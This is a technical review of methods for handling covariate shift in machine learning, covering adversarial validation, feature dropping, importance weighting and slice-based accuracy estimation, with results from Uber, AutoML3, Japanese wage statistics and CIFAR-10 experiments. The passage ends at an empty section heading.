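Uber's user-targeting system, MaLTA, builds models that predict which users will take up a new product or service. Other systems used these predictions for weeks before any feedback arrived, so there were often no recent labels to show whether a shift had harmed the models. Pan, Pham and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in Automated Machine Learning Systems*, therefore trained a domain classifier on unlabelled data to detect shift. They tested three corrections: dropping the features that reveal the shift, choosing a validation set that resembles deployment, and importance weighting.

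This use of a domain classifier is called adversarial validation, and it became known through data science competitions. FastML's *Adversarial validation, part one* describes a competition on bank customers' satisfaction in which there was no shift. Domain classifiers had an AUC between 49.8% and 50.1%, and ordinary validation predicted the competition scores fairly well.

FastML's *Adversarial validation, part two* uses financial data on which a domain classifier reached 87%. Ordinary validation slightly favoured a model with added products of features over a simpler one (AUC 53.6% against 53.5%), but the simpler model did better on the competition's test data (52.8% against 51.8%). Validating on the 5,000 training examples that looked most like test data also put the simpler model ahead, although two models are too few to show that the method works in general.

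### The three procedures

All three corrections use s(x), the domain classifier's probability that input x came from deployment. Pan and colleagues call it the propensity score, by analogy with causal inference.

To drop features, the developer proceeds as follows.

1. Train the domain classifier and measure its AUC.
2. If the AUC is above a chosen threshold, remove the features that contributed most to separating the samples. These must rank in the top x% by importance and also exceed a minimum importance, such as 0.1.
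3. Retrain the classifier on the remaining features and repeat.
4. Once the AUC is below the threshold, train the prediction model on the features that are left, without weights.

To choose a validation set, the developer matches training examples to deployment inputs.

1. Match deployment inputs to the training examples with the nearest values of s(x).
2. For s(x) and each feature, divide the difference between the matched and deployment means by √(½(matched variance + deployment variance)). Accept the match if the results are below 0.1, and otherwise adjust how close a match must be.
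3. Use the matched examples, perhaps 20% of the training data, for validation and train on the rest.

If too few examples match, the developer takes those with the highest s(x), as FastML did.

Importance weighting gives each training example the weight s(x)/(1 − s(x)), the classifier's odds. The weights omit the correction for sample sizes, but this does no harm in training. Pan and colleagues trim the weights of examples with s(x) close to 1 so that a few examples do not dominate. Trimming makes the result less variable but also reduces the influence of the examples that most resemble deployment.

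### Results on eight datasets

Seven of the datasets came from AutoML3, a 2018 competition on data that change over time. Most of its data came from business applications such as online advertising and recommendation, according to *AutoML @ NeurIPS 2018 challenge* (Escalante, Tu and colleagues, 2019). The organisers supplied the data in chronological blocks. The training sets that Pan and colleagues used ranged from 4,000 to 16 million examples, with three or four later blocks for testing.

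The Uber dataset contained four snapshots of users in the Asia-Pacific region, taken between November 2019 and February 2020, with 309 features per user. Pan and colleagues trained on the first snapshot and tested on the other three.

The domain classifier's AUC was 49% on the ADA dataset, between 98% and 100% on the other six public datasets, and 100% on Uber's. The table shows the prediction model's AUC for separating positive from negative examples in later data, averaged over the three later snapshots for Uber. For dropping features, Pan and colleagues tried three domain classifiers: a single decision tree, a random forest (an average of many trees) and boosted trees (a sequence of trees, each correcting the errors of those before it).

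| Test AUC (%) | No correction | Validation selection | Weighting | Dropping, single tree | Dropping, forest | Dropping, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | 92.14 | 92.12 | 92.17 | 92.14 | 92.14 | 92.14 |
| RL | 64.07 | 63.83 | 62.35 | 64.82 | 64.41 | 52.44 |
| AA | 70.68 | 68.74 | 66.18 | 72.27 | 72.40 | 71.67 |
| B | 57.12 | 55.23 | 54.47 | 59.68 | 59.75 | 60.06 |
| C | 67.47 | 65.08 | 64.19 | 70.16 | 71.18 | 69.36 |
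| D | 63.14 | 62.72 | 60.45 | 65.61 | 65.26 | 62.11 |
| E | 81.93 | 81.67 | 79.66 | 83.87 | 83.97 | 83.73 |
| Uber | 62.01 | 62.04 | 62.47 | 62.45 | 62.44 | 64.24 |

On ADA, where there was no detectable shift, no correction changed the AUC by more than 0.03 points. On the other six public datasets, weighting lowered it by 1.7 to 4.5 points and validation selection by 0.2 to 2.4. Using a single tree or a forest to drop features raised the AUC on all six, by 0.3 to 3.7 points.

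Boosted trees worked best on Uber's data, keeping 281 of the 309 features and raising the average AUC by 2.2 points, or 3.6%. The paper's text gives 3.9%, which matches the table in an earlier version. The gain was largest on the second snapshot (3.1 points), which the domain classifier had compared with the first, but it persisted on the third and fourth (1.9 and 1.7 points). On this data, weighting helped slightly.

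How well dropping features worked depended on the classifier. With boosted trees, the AUC on RL fell to 52%, barely better than guessing, and the average over the six shifted public datasets was 0.8 points lower than with no correction. With a single tree or a forest, the gain on Uber's data was only 0.4 points. Pan and colleagues suggest that boosted trees did better on Uber's data because 28% of the values were missing. Their boosted-tree software handles missing values directly, whereas for the other two classifiers they replaced missing numbers with zero.

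A developer without deployment labels could not easily have made the right choice. On Uber's validation data, the models trained after dropping features had AUCs of 69.3% with boosted trees and 69.0% with each of the others, so these scores gave little indication of the difference on later data.

### Why near-perfect detection makes weighting fail

The domain classifier's AUC sets a limit on the effective sample size, whatever the distributions are. Rank the training inputs by w(x), and let u be an input's rank on a scale from 0 to 1. A deployment input at rank u scores above a share u of the training inputs, so the best possible AUC is the training average of w × u. For a given AUC, the average of w² is smallest when w is zero up to some rank and then rises in a straight line. This gives

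```
effective size / n  =  1 / (training average of w²)  ≤  (9/4) × (1 − AUC)      if AUC ≥ 2/3
```

The effective sample size is therefore at most 4.5% of the training set at an AUC of 98%, and at most 0.07% at an AUC of 99.97%. It can be far lower, as with the shifted normals, where it is 0.02% at an AUC of 98%.

Discarding the examples without good matches does not solve the problem. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit for causal inference that also holds when deployment and training inputs replace treated and untreated people. If the best classifier is right 99% of the time, at most 10% of the pooled inputs can have s(x) between 0.1 and 0.9, so keeping only those discards at least 90% of the data. D'Amour and colleagues suggest removing information from the features instead, as dropping features does.

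Pan and colleagues conjecture that noisy propensity scores increased the variance of weighting by more than they reduced its bias. Poor overlap would produce such noise because it leaves few examples for learning the odds. But poor overlap doesn't fully explain the results, since weighting did no harm on Uber's data, where the domain AUC was also 100%.

Another drawback of validation selection is that it holds out the training examples most like the deployment data, so the model trains only on the less relevant ones.

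### Calibration, time-like features and concept shift

Poor calibration may also have made the weights inaccurate, since a tree ensemble can separate two samples almost perfectly and still estimate the odds badly. In the procedure that Pan and colleagues describe, the classifier also scores the training inputs it was fitted on, which makes memorisation more likely. Memorised noise should have produced bad weights on ADA too, but weighting did no harm there. This is evidence against memorisation as the main cause, but it is weak because ADA is a single dataset.

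A more specific explanation is that some features act like a clock. Suppose each record has a serial number, running from 1 to 1 million in training and from 1,000,001 in deployment. The serial number separates the samples perfectly, so overlap is zero even if every other feature has the same distribution in both. It can also harm the prediction model. A decision tree that splits at 950,000 sends every deployment input down the same branch, which it learned from only 5% of the training data. Dropping the serial number restores the overlap and removes this split.

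Pan and colleagues excluded date columns from the public datasets, but other features can still reveal the period. For example, user and item IDs change as new users and items arrive. Escalante and colleagues mention IDs of this kind with very many distinct values and say they have proved useful for prediction, so dropping them may lose information.

Concept shift could also explain part of the drop in performance. Pan and colleagues call their problem "concept drift", but a domain classifier trained only on inputs cannot detect concept shift. Even with the best feature-dropping result on Uber's data, the AUC was 69.3% on validation data from the first snapshot and 64.2% on later snapshots. If the relation between features and labels had changed, matching the inputs would not have closed that gap.

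*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) gives a method for separating these explanations. One discriminator uses only the inputs, and the other also uses the labels. If the labels help to tell the periods apart, the relationship between inputs and labels has probably changed. The method distinguished concept shift from covariate shift perfectly in its constructed tests. It gave a false signal in one case where the first discriminator was too simple to represent the change in inputs. The AutoML3 organisers released each block's labels after collecting the predictions, so this test could be run on their data.

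### What dropping a feature assumes

Let t be the dropped feature and z the remaining ones. Under covariate shift, the relation that the model learns from z and the relation it needs in deployment are

```
training:    p(y|z) = Σ p(t|z) p(y|z, t)
deployment:  q(y|z) = Σ q(t|z) p(y|z, t)
```

These are equal if t has no effect on the label once z is known, as with the serial number, or if the distribution of t given z has not changed. Otherwise, dropping t turns covariate shift into concept shift.

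Suppose 10% of users in training and 60% in deployment are new, and that 30% of new users and 10% of established users buy a product. A model with account age as a feature can predict both rates correctly in deployment without weights. If the developer drops that feature and the others carry no information about it, the model predicts 12% for everyone, while the actual rate in deployment is 22%. It also can no longer rank new users above established ones.

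The domain classifier is trained without the labels, so it cannot distinguish the harmless serial number from the useful account age. This may be why dropping features on RL left a model with almost no ability to predict. Causal inference has a similar rule, but it also considers the outcome. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* recommends leaving out variables that affect only who receives the treatment, because they make estimates less precise, but keeping those that also affect the outcome. It advises using knowledge of the subject to decide which to keep.

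Maia Polo and Vicente instead used the training labels to choose features by how much information they gave about the label, before estimating any weights. They warn that reducing the number of features can still discard useful information or break the covariate shift assumption.

### Later tests on loans and app installs

The closest later comparison, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2021), uses loans from the lending platform Lending Club, with 247,276 from January 2018 to June 2019 for training and 29,409 later ones for testing. The domain classifier's AUC was 96.8%.

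| Method | Test AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 72.37 |
| Weighting by s(x) | 72.02 |
| Training and validating only on the 75% of loans most like the test set | 73.15 |
| Training on all loans, validating only on the 40% most like the test set | 73.27 |

Weighting again did slightly worse than no correction, although Qian and colleagues weighted by the probability s(x) instead of the odds. Their weights are therefore proportional to a bounded ratio, q/(αq + (1 − α)p) with α ≈ 0.11, and the largest weights were much smaller than the odds would have given.

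Validation selection helped here, unlike in Pan and colleagues' experiments, likely in part because Qian and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split the loans most like the test set into five folds and used each for validation in turn, so four-fifths of those loans were always available for training. The gain is probably overstated, because the researchers tried 20 cut-offs and reported the one with the best test AUC. They also kept only loans that borrowers had repaid or the lender had written off, so recent loans could enter the test set only if they had ended early. Part of the shift may come from this selection.

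Dropping features has less direct support. *Lightweight Boosting Models for User Response Prediction Using Adversarial Validation* (Kim and Lee, 2023) describes an entry in a competition to predict app installs. Kim and Lee trained a separate domain classifier on each feature, dropped every feature with an AUC of 75% or more, and finished ninth. They did not report the result without this step, so its contribution is unknown. Their rule would have dropped the account-age feature in the example above, which has an AUC of exactly 75%. Testing features one at a time can also miss many small shifts that add up to a large one.

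All these methods need a sample of deployment inputs before the model makes its predictions. *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation* (2020) points out that adversarial validation cannot be applied without one.

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) uses the domain classifier to explain a credit risk model's loss of performance before deciding whether to correct anything. It first restricts the comparison to inputs found in both periods. It then reweights the older data to match the newer inputs and recalculates how well the model separates good borrowers from bad. If the remaining decline is within the permitted limit, the framework attributes the loss largely to covariate shift; otherwise, the investigation continues.

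*When to Trust a PFN* also found detection more dependable than adaptation, though it tested a different kind of correction. It evaluated a model for tabular data whose developers had pretrained it on simulated gradual changes to make it resistant to drift. On average, this model lost slightly more performance under shift than the standard model. A developer can't verify in advance that a new shift resembles those the model was trained to handle.

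## Reweighting on a few features: wages in Japan and evaluation by slices

Pan and colleagues dropped features from Uber's prediction model, which can make a model worse. A developer can instead keep all the features in the model and drop some only from the comparison between training and deployment inputs. The weights then depend only on a few chosen features, such as age and education. This usually gives a larger effective sample size, but the weighted average will be wrong if the samples still differ in a way that affects the quantity being averaged.

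### Pay rises among Japanese job-changers

In *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics*, Takada and Izumi (2025) used such weights to produce early figures for an official labour statistic, the share of job-changers whose pay rises by more than 10%. Japan's labour ministry calculates it from a survey and publishes it with a delay of 6 to 13 months. Recruit Agent, the country's largest private employment agency, knows its own clients' pay before and after a move almost immediately.

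The agency handles fewer than 5% of job changes, and its clients are not typical of job-changers. In the second half of 2018, they were 31 years old on average, and 79% had a degree. Among all full-time job-changers in the official survey, the average age was 40, and 35% had a degree.

The agency's clients are the training sample here, because their outcomes are known, and all full-time job-changers are the deployment population. Comparing the two on education alone gives these weights:

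| Education | Agency share p | National share q | w = q/p | p × w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| No degree | 0.21 | 0.65 | 3.10 | 2.01 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 2.17 |

The effective sample size is 1/2.17, or about 46% of the records. The agency places about 50,000 people a year, so the 25,000 records from half a year would be equivalent to about 11,500 unweighted records, which is still a large sample after correcting the shift. The shift is also easy to detect, because with only 50 people from each group, the gap in education would already be about five standard errors.

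Weighting on age as well as education reduces the effective sample size further. If ages were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 years in both groups, and independent of education, the effective sample size would be about 21% of the number of records, which is still more than 5,000.

The survey records for the current half-year are not yet available, so Takada and Izumi also have to predict the deployment sample.

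1. Forecast how many people will find jobs through each channel, such as agencies, advertisements and personal contacts, mainly from past survey counts.
2. Fill each channel with people drawn at random from the survey of a year earlier.
3. Estimate the ratio of this constructed sample to the agency's current records by unconstrained least squares. One version uses all nine items that the two sources share, and another uses only age, education and the size of the previous employer.
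4. Calculate the weighted share of agency clients whose pay rose by more than 10%. Alternatively, train a model on the weighted records and average its predictions over the constructed sample.
5. Multiply the result by a constant β, the average ratio of the official figure to this estimate in earlier half-years.

Takada and Izumi include the last step because they doubt that the recorded items explain the whole difference. Employers pay a fee for each person they hire through the agency, so the agency's job seekers may be more sought after than other people of the same age and education.

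Suppose 40% of the agency's graduates and 25% of its other clients get the pay rise. Reweighting lowers the estimate from 37% to 30%. If the national rates are a fifth lower in both groups, at 32% and 20%, the true share is 24%, and the estimate is right only after it is multiplied by β = 0.8. Since β comes from past official figures, the method needs some deployment labels, though not current ones. It also needs the remaining bias to stay stable.

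The benchmark was a simple extrapolation that multiplied the official figure from a year earlier by the growth in the agency's unweighted share since then. The table gives the mean absolute error against the final official figures over 11 half-years between 2013 and 2018.

| Method | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 2.55 |
| Weighting on three items | 1.85 |
| Weighting on all items | 1.82 |
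| Weighting on all items, then a random forest | 1.60 |

Some of this improvement may come from averaging rather than from the weights. Extrapolation amounts to multiplying the agency's current share by the ratio of official to agency figures from one past half-year, whereas β averages several such ratios and is therefore less noisy. An unweighted estimate with an averaged β would have separated the two effects, but the experiment did not include one.

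The figure of 1.60 is also the best of 12 variants with a trained model, six of which beat extrapolation significantly at the 5% level. As Takada and Izumi describe β, it includes the half-year just before the target, but for estimates made in early July, the ministry would not publish the figure for that half-year until late August.

The remaining bias seems fairly stable. When Takada and Izumi fitted β to all the half-years, including later ones, the errors from weighting alone fell only to 1.62 with three items and 1.67 with all items.

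### When a feature can be ignored

Let g stand for the chosen features, so that the weight is v(g) = q(g)/p(g). Then

```
training average of v(g) × loss
   = Σ p(g) v(g) × (training average of the loss within g)
   = Σ q(g) × (training average of the loss within g)

deployment average of the loss
   = Σ q(g) × (deployment average of the loss within g)
```

The two agree if the average loss within each group is the same in training as in deployment. For the wage statistic, the same must be true of the average pay rise. Under covariate shift, this holds if, within each group, the ignored features keep the same distribution or have no effect on the outcome or the model's error. The condition for dropping a feature from a model is similar.

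Suppose the developer of the photograph classifier compares the samples only on whether a photograph is light or dark, which merges dusk and night. Dark photographs make up 40% of training and 80% of deployment, so their weight is 2. The effective size of 1,000 training photographs rises from 349 to 600, but the estimated deployment error is now 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.175 = 15%, and the true error is 24%. The estimate is too low because night photographs are a quarter of the dark ones in training and five-eighths in deployment, and the model errs on them far more often than on dusk photographs. If the model's error were the same at dusk and at night, merging them would not bias the estimate.

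The effective size rises because v(g) is the average of w(x) over the training inputs in a group. Dusk and night photographs had weights of 1 and 5, and now all have a weight of 2. Replacing unequal weights with their average reduces the average of w².

### Estimating accuracy from slices

In *MANDOLINE*, Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to predicting a finished model's accuracy on unlabelled deployment data. Their method, Mandoline, starts from a labelled validation set that resembles the training data. The user writes "slicing functions", yes-or-no questions about an input, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not". The weights depend only on the answers to these questions.

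This can restore overlap because inputs with the same answers count as the same. The validation set only needs to contain every combination of answers that occurs in deployment. In one simulation, Chen and colleagues added an irrelevant feature that was always 1 in deployment and rarely 1 in the validation data. When 1s were rare enough in the validation data, weighting on all the features gave a worse estimate than no weighting. Mandoline did not use the feature, and its error was about 1% of the gap it had to correct.

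Eight slicing functions can give 256 combinations of answers, and counting each one separately would be noisy. Mandoline therefore models the ratio as the exponential of a weighted sum of the answers and of selected pairs of answers, much as Tsuboi and colleagues did with features.

Slicing functions can also be wrong. For each function, the user can supply the probability that an input really has the property, given the function's output. Mandoline then estimates the density ratio for the true property and averages it over these probabilities to get each example's weight.

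This correction can leave the weights of individual comments unchanged. Suppose 10% of validation comments and 50% of deployment comments are sarcastic, and a slicing function flags 80% of sarcastic comments and 10% of the others. It then flags 17% of validation comments and 45% of deployment comments. With the right probabilities, Mandoline recovers the true ratios, 5 for sarcastic comments and 0.56 for the rest. But only 47% of the flagged validation comments are sarcastic, so each flagged comment gets a weight of 0.47 × 5 + 0.53 × 0.56 = 2.65. Dividing 45% by 17% gives the same weight without the correction.

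If the model is wrong on 40% of sarcastic comments and 10% of the others, both calculations give an estimated deployment error of 17%, but the true error is 25%. The flagged group does not meet the condition above, because sarcastic comments make up 47% of it in validation and 89% in deployment. With a single slicing function, the correction changes the weights only if the function's error rates differ between the two data sets. The correction did help in a simulation with two related slicing functions of moderate accuracy. Chen and colleagues did not use it in the three experiments below.

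The table shows the average absolute difference between the estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The other weighting methods used features computed by neural networks.

| Method | CelebA (faces) | CivilComments | MNLI | MNLI, worst of 8 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1.74 | 1.62 | 6.2 | 15.6 |
| Domain classifier | 0.53 | 0.03 | 5.5 | 17.9 |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.76 | 1.25 | 5.7 | 14.6 |
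| Least squares | 1.76 | 0.39 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| Mandoline | 0.16 | 0.12 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

For CelebA, the experimenters made 30% of the deployment images blurry, compared with 1% of the validation images, and used blurriness as the only slice. The model was right on 97.5% of sharp images and 91% of blurry ones, which gives an estimate of 0.7 × 97.5 + 0.3 × 91 = 95.6%, matching the true accuracy. Blurry images have a weight of 30, so the effective sample size is only about a tenth of the validation set, but that was plenty because the set had more than 100,000 images.

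CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the slices recorded which of eight identity groups a comment mentioned. A domain classifier that used all the features beat Mandoline on this dataset. The experimenters created the shift by discarding different shares of comments from each combination of groups, so deployment contained no new kinds of comment and lack of overlap was not a problem. Replacing the human-made identity labels with simple keyword searches did not make Mandoline less accurate, and its average error was 0.10 points.

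MNLI was a harder test. The models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The validation set, SNLI, covers a single genre, while MNLI covers many. The slices were defined only by the model's answer and its uncertainty. Reweighting on them relies on the assumption that predictions with the same answer and similar confidence are equally accurate in both data sets, which is close to the assumption behind Garg and colleagues' confidence threshold.

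The domain classifier raised the accuracy estimate for all eight models, although three of them did worse on MNLI. Mandoline got the direction of the change right for seven of the eight. Weighting each combination of answers by its frequency had the same largest error as Mandoline, 5.9 points, so the slices seem to have mattered more than the new estimator. But a domain classifier fitted to the same slices had a largest error of 15.7 points.

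In another experiment, missing slices greatly increased the error in estimated accuracy. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first, but follows from it only half the time. In SNLI, the second sentence follows in 98% of such pairs. Chen and colleagues moved 300 HANS examples into the SNLI validation set and estimated accuracy on the rest of HANS. With only a slice for shared words, the estimates were off by an average of 16.9 points. Adding slices for signs of contradiction, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced the average error to 5.9 points.

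A domain classifier that had learned to pick out the 300 HANS examples gave an error of 1.2 points by itself and 0.6 when added as an extra slice. But this estimate relies mostly on 300 labelled deployment examples, which a developer could have used to measure the accuracy directly. Without deployment labels, the developer also couldn't see the error fall as slices were added, so wouldn't know when to stop adding them.

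### Letting the data choose the features

Features can also be selected automatically. Maia Polo and Vicente's rule that removing features never lowers the effective sample size still holds when the features are chosen using data, as long as those data are separate from the data later used for weighting. The rule also covers projections onto fewer dimensions. In their 20 comparisons on real data, half regression and half classification, weighting on all features with the true weights did worse than no weighting in 19. Selecting features first and estimating the weights from the selected features did better than no weighting in 15.

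On California housing prices, for instance, the true weights raised the regression error by 50%, and selecting about five of the 32 features lowered it by 16%. The prediction models in the runs with selected features also used only those features, and no unweighted run used the same features, so some of the gain may come from feature selection rather than better weights.

Wang and Rudin (2017), in *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift*, reduce the inputs to at most a few dimensions, often one. They look for a projection that gives a low weighted prediction loss, with a penalty for uneven weights. They also bound the bias from this reduction by the product of two quantities: how much the discarded part of the input shifts among inputs with the same projection, and how much the loss varies among those inputs. The bias is therefore zero if either quantity is zero.

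They constructed two examples with 12 features. Only the first two features affect the label, and the second affects it much more than the first. In the first example, each of the ten irrelevant features is positive 10% of the time in training and 90% of the time in deployment. Weighting on all 12 features would reduce the effective sample size to about one five-billionth of the training set, whereas weighting on the second feature alone would reduce it to half. With 200 training points, the method found the second feature and had an error of 0.14, compared with 0.25 for both unweighted training and weighting on all the features.

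In the second example, the two relevant features always have the same absolute value in training, though their signs sometimes differ, and are independent in deployment. The first feature therefore looks as useful as the second in training, and the method gave them about equal importance. Its error rose to 0.22. Weighting on both features would not have solved this either, because training contains no examples in which their absolute values differ.

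Wang and Rudin report that on real data the reduction "helps sometimes but not always". In one test, they predicted depression among Americans aged 18 to 24, using survey data in which this group made up about a tenth of the people. Reducing 27 features to one dimension kept the effective sample size close to the size of the full training set. The advantage over ordinary weighting was largest when labelled data were scarce. It was smaller with 1,500 labelled examples, when the lower variance no longer made up as well for the bias.

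Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, replace the linear projection with a neural network that learns a small set of features from the training labels, then estimate the ratio on those features and train a weighted model. Their error bound shrinks at a rate that depends on the number of learned features instead of the number of original features. For functions with limited slope, halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data with two learned features and about 4 million times as much with 20 original features. The method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six data sets.

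The faster rate holds only if the learned features keep everything in the input that helps predict the label in both populations. Otherwise, Jiao and colleagues' bound includes an extra term for the lost information. Training labels may not reveal this loss if a feature matters mainly for inputs that are rare in training.

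## Weighted training of neural networks on images

Even with good overlap and exact weights, weighting may hardly change a trained model. Training minimizes the weighted loss, and a model that fits every training example perfectly has the lowest loss under any weights. Large neural networks often come close to such a fit.

### When correct weights change the fitted model

Shimodaira's case for weighting applies only to a misspecified model, one whose parameters cannot reproduce the true relation between inputs and outputs. Such a model must make errors on some inputs, and the weights determine which ones. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024) explain in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* that if the model is correctly specified, the same parameters minimise the error in training and in deployment, so unweighted training finds them given enough data.

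Suppose that y = x² exactly, that training inputs follow N(0, 1) and deployment inputs N(1, 1), and that a developer fits a straight line by least squares. In training, x and x² are uncorrelated, so the best line is flat, at the average of x², which is 1. With the true weights, the best line is y = 2x. Writing a deployment input as x = 1 + z, where z is standard normal, gives the two deployment errors:

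```
unweighted line y = 1:    x² − 1  = 2z + z²     average square = 4 + 3 = 7
weighted line y = 2x:     x² − 2x = z² − 1      average square = 2
```

On the training distribution the errors are reversed, with 2 for the flat line and 7 for the sloping one. A quadratic model has an error of 0 on both distributions, whether or not it is trained with weights.

If the outputs also contain random noise, weighting makes the quadratic model worse. With a noise variance of 1 and 1,000 training examples, the fitted quadratic's average squared distance from the true curve in deployment is about 0.0065 without weights and 0.018 with them. The error with weights is 2.72 times as large, and this factor is the average of w² for this shift.

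A compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. Kimura and Hino trace this method to Shimodaira and describe it as more stable but biased. In the line example, the weights w^λ make the training data resemble N(λ, 1).

| λ | Fitted line | Deployment error | Effective size of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | y = 1 | 7 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | y = x + 0.75 | 3.06 | 779 |
| 1 | y = 2x | 2 | 368 |

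Halving the exponent λ keeps about four-fifths of the improvement and more than doubles the effective sample size. Developers usually choose λ by weighted cross-validation or a similar criterion. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that using a single value ignores uncertainty about which is best, and combines models instead.

Kato and colleagues reduce the dependence on weights in another way. They first fit a flexible model, use its predictions as stand-in labels for the deployment inputs, and fit the simple model to those. They use the density ratio only to correct for the flexible model's errors, which they estimate from the labelled training data. The result converges to the best simple model if either the flexible model or the estimated ratio converges to the truth. In the example, a fitted quadratic would supply labels close to x² for the deployment inputs,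 and a line fitted to those labels would be close to y = 2x even without weights.

### Class weights that fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights still affect networks that can fit all their training data. In their main experiment, they trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, split evenly between the two. They multiplied the loss on one class by a constant, with ratios from 256:1 in favour of dogs to 1:256, and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) from nine random starting points. They counted how many test images each network classified as dogs.

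Early in training, the networks with larger dog weights classified many more images as dogs. The differences shrank as training went on, and for most ratios the final networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. At the end of training, an average of 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure compares majority votes over the nine starting points, which removes some random variation, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. They provide no evidence, however, that a 256-fold change in weight affected the labels more than a new random starting point did.

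The effect of the weights also faded with another optimiser, with images of cars and trucks, and with BERT, a pretrained language model that Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. It faded even when they gave 5% of the training images in each class the wrong label. If 5% of cat photographs are labelled "dog" and each dog label counts 256 times as much as a cat label, the expected weight on a typical cat photograph is 0.05 × 256 = 12.8 for dog and 0.95 for cat. A classifier that minimises expected weighted loss would therefore call every image a dog. The networks instead fitted the wrong labels individually, and the proportion of images they called dogs hardly changed.

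Byrd and Lipton chose these class weights by hand rather than estimating them as density ratios. The test data in the cat and dog experiment had no matching shift, so the experiment shows whether weights change a network, not whether the right weights improve it. In a separate test with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, they imitated label shift by weighting the test accuracy in the same way as the training loss. Weighting helped at first, but the benefit disappeared with further training, after as many as 200 epochs for some networks. Lipton and colleagues had earlier found that label-shift weights improved predictions on CIFAR-10, but they had trained for only 10 epochs.

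When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the training images from one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other class. Giving larger weights to the images left in the reduced class did not restore the balance.

### Why the weights stop mattering

The usual classification loss never reaches its minimum on data that a model can separate perfectly. Doubling all the parameters of a linear classifier leaves its boundary in place but makes every correct prediction more confident, which lowers the loss. Training therefore keeps increasing the parameters.

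Take one cat at x = −1 and one dog at x = 1, and a classifier with the score c(x − t), where t is the boundary and c is the steepness. Each example's loss is exp(−margin), where the margin is the score in favour of the correct class. If the dog has a weight of 256,

```
loss = 256 exp(−c(1 − t)) + exp(−c(1 + t))

lowest at   t = −ln(256) / (2c) = −2.77 / c
```

| Steepness c | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
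|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best boundary t | −0.92 | −0.28 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

At c = 3, the weight moves the boundary almost to the cat. As c grows, the boundary returns to 0, where it would be with equal weights. Multiplying an exponential loss by 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln(256) ≈ 5.5, which matters less as the margins grow.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves this for linear classifiers in general. On separable data, gradient descent with any positive weights within fixed limits converges to the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples of either class. That boundary depends only on where the examples are. Discarding examples can move it, which may be why removing images had an effect that weighting could not undo.

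However, convergence is very slow. The bound on the distance from the maximum-margin solution shrinks in proportion to 1/log(number of steps), so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. The weights affect the constant in this bound. Convergence is faster if the weights are largest for the examples nearest the decision boundary, but density ratios are not necessarily largest there.

If a linear classifier cannot separate the data, the weights have a permanent effect. Xu and colleagues show that the weights then determine the solution in the directions where the classes overlap. Weights have a similar effect in regression when fitting a line to a curve.

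Xu and colleagues prove that the parameters of neural networks again grow without limit whatever the weights, but only under conditions that many practical networks do not meet, such as having no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input). Byrd and Lipton's experiments are therefore the main evidence that the effect of the weights also fades in ordinary networks.

### Stopping early, penalties and other losses

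The two-point example suggests several ways to keep the effect of weights. One is to stop training while c is still small, as developers commonly do with some models, such as BERT, which they usually fine-tune for three or four epochs. The networks with extreme weights in Byrd and Lipton's test took over 100 epochs to settle, so weights could make a real difference to a model trained in the usual way, including when developers retrain a language model's reward model.

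L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, also limits c. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it restored part of the effect of weighting. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not penalise large parameters and did not restore any of this effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, preserved some of it in a deeper network even after 1,000 epochs, for reasons that remain unclear.

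Byrd and Lipton consider the penalty hard to rely on in practice, because the boundary shift of 2.77/c depends on both the penalty and the weights. Correct weights with the wrong penalty still give the wrong boundary.

Vo (2025) repeated several of these tests in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*. On images of cats and dogs, with ratios up to 128:1, the effect of weighting disappeared after about 230 epochs. L2 regularisation again preserved some of it and dropout did not. But when Vo removed up to fifteen-sixteenths of one class, weighting did not correct the imbalance even with L2 regularisation.

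Vo also tried covariate shift in a task of telling animals from vehicles, by changing the proportions of cats to dogs and of cars to trucks. All the networks had a test accuracy of about 50.3%, including the one trained without shift. Vo attributes this to the variety within each class. But similar networks can tell cats from dogs, so a fault in the set-up seems at least as likely, and the result is little evidence about weighting.

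Changing the loss could also help, because Xu and colleagues' proof requires one that falls exponentially as the margin grows. Suppose the loss on a correctly classified example is 1/margin instead. In the two-point example, the total is then

```
256 / (c(1 − t)) + 1 / (c(1 + t)),   lowest at t = −15/17 = −0.88 for every c
```

The steepness c divides both terms equally, so the weight has the same effect however large c becomes. This is not true of squared error, because a network that reproduces every training label exactly has zero squared error however the examples are weighted.

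### Weights from the network's own features

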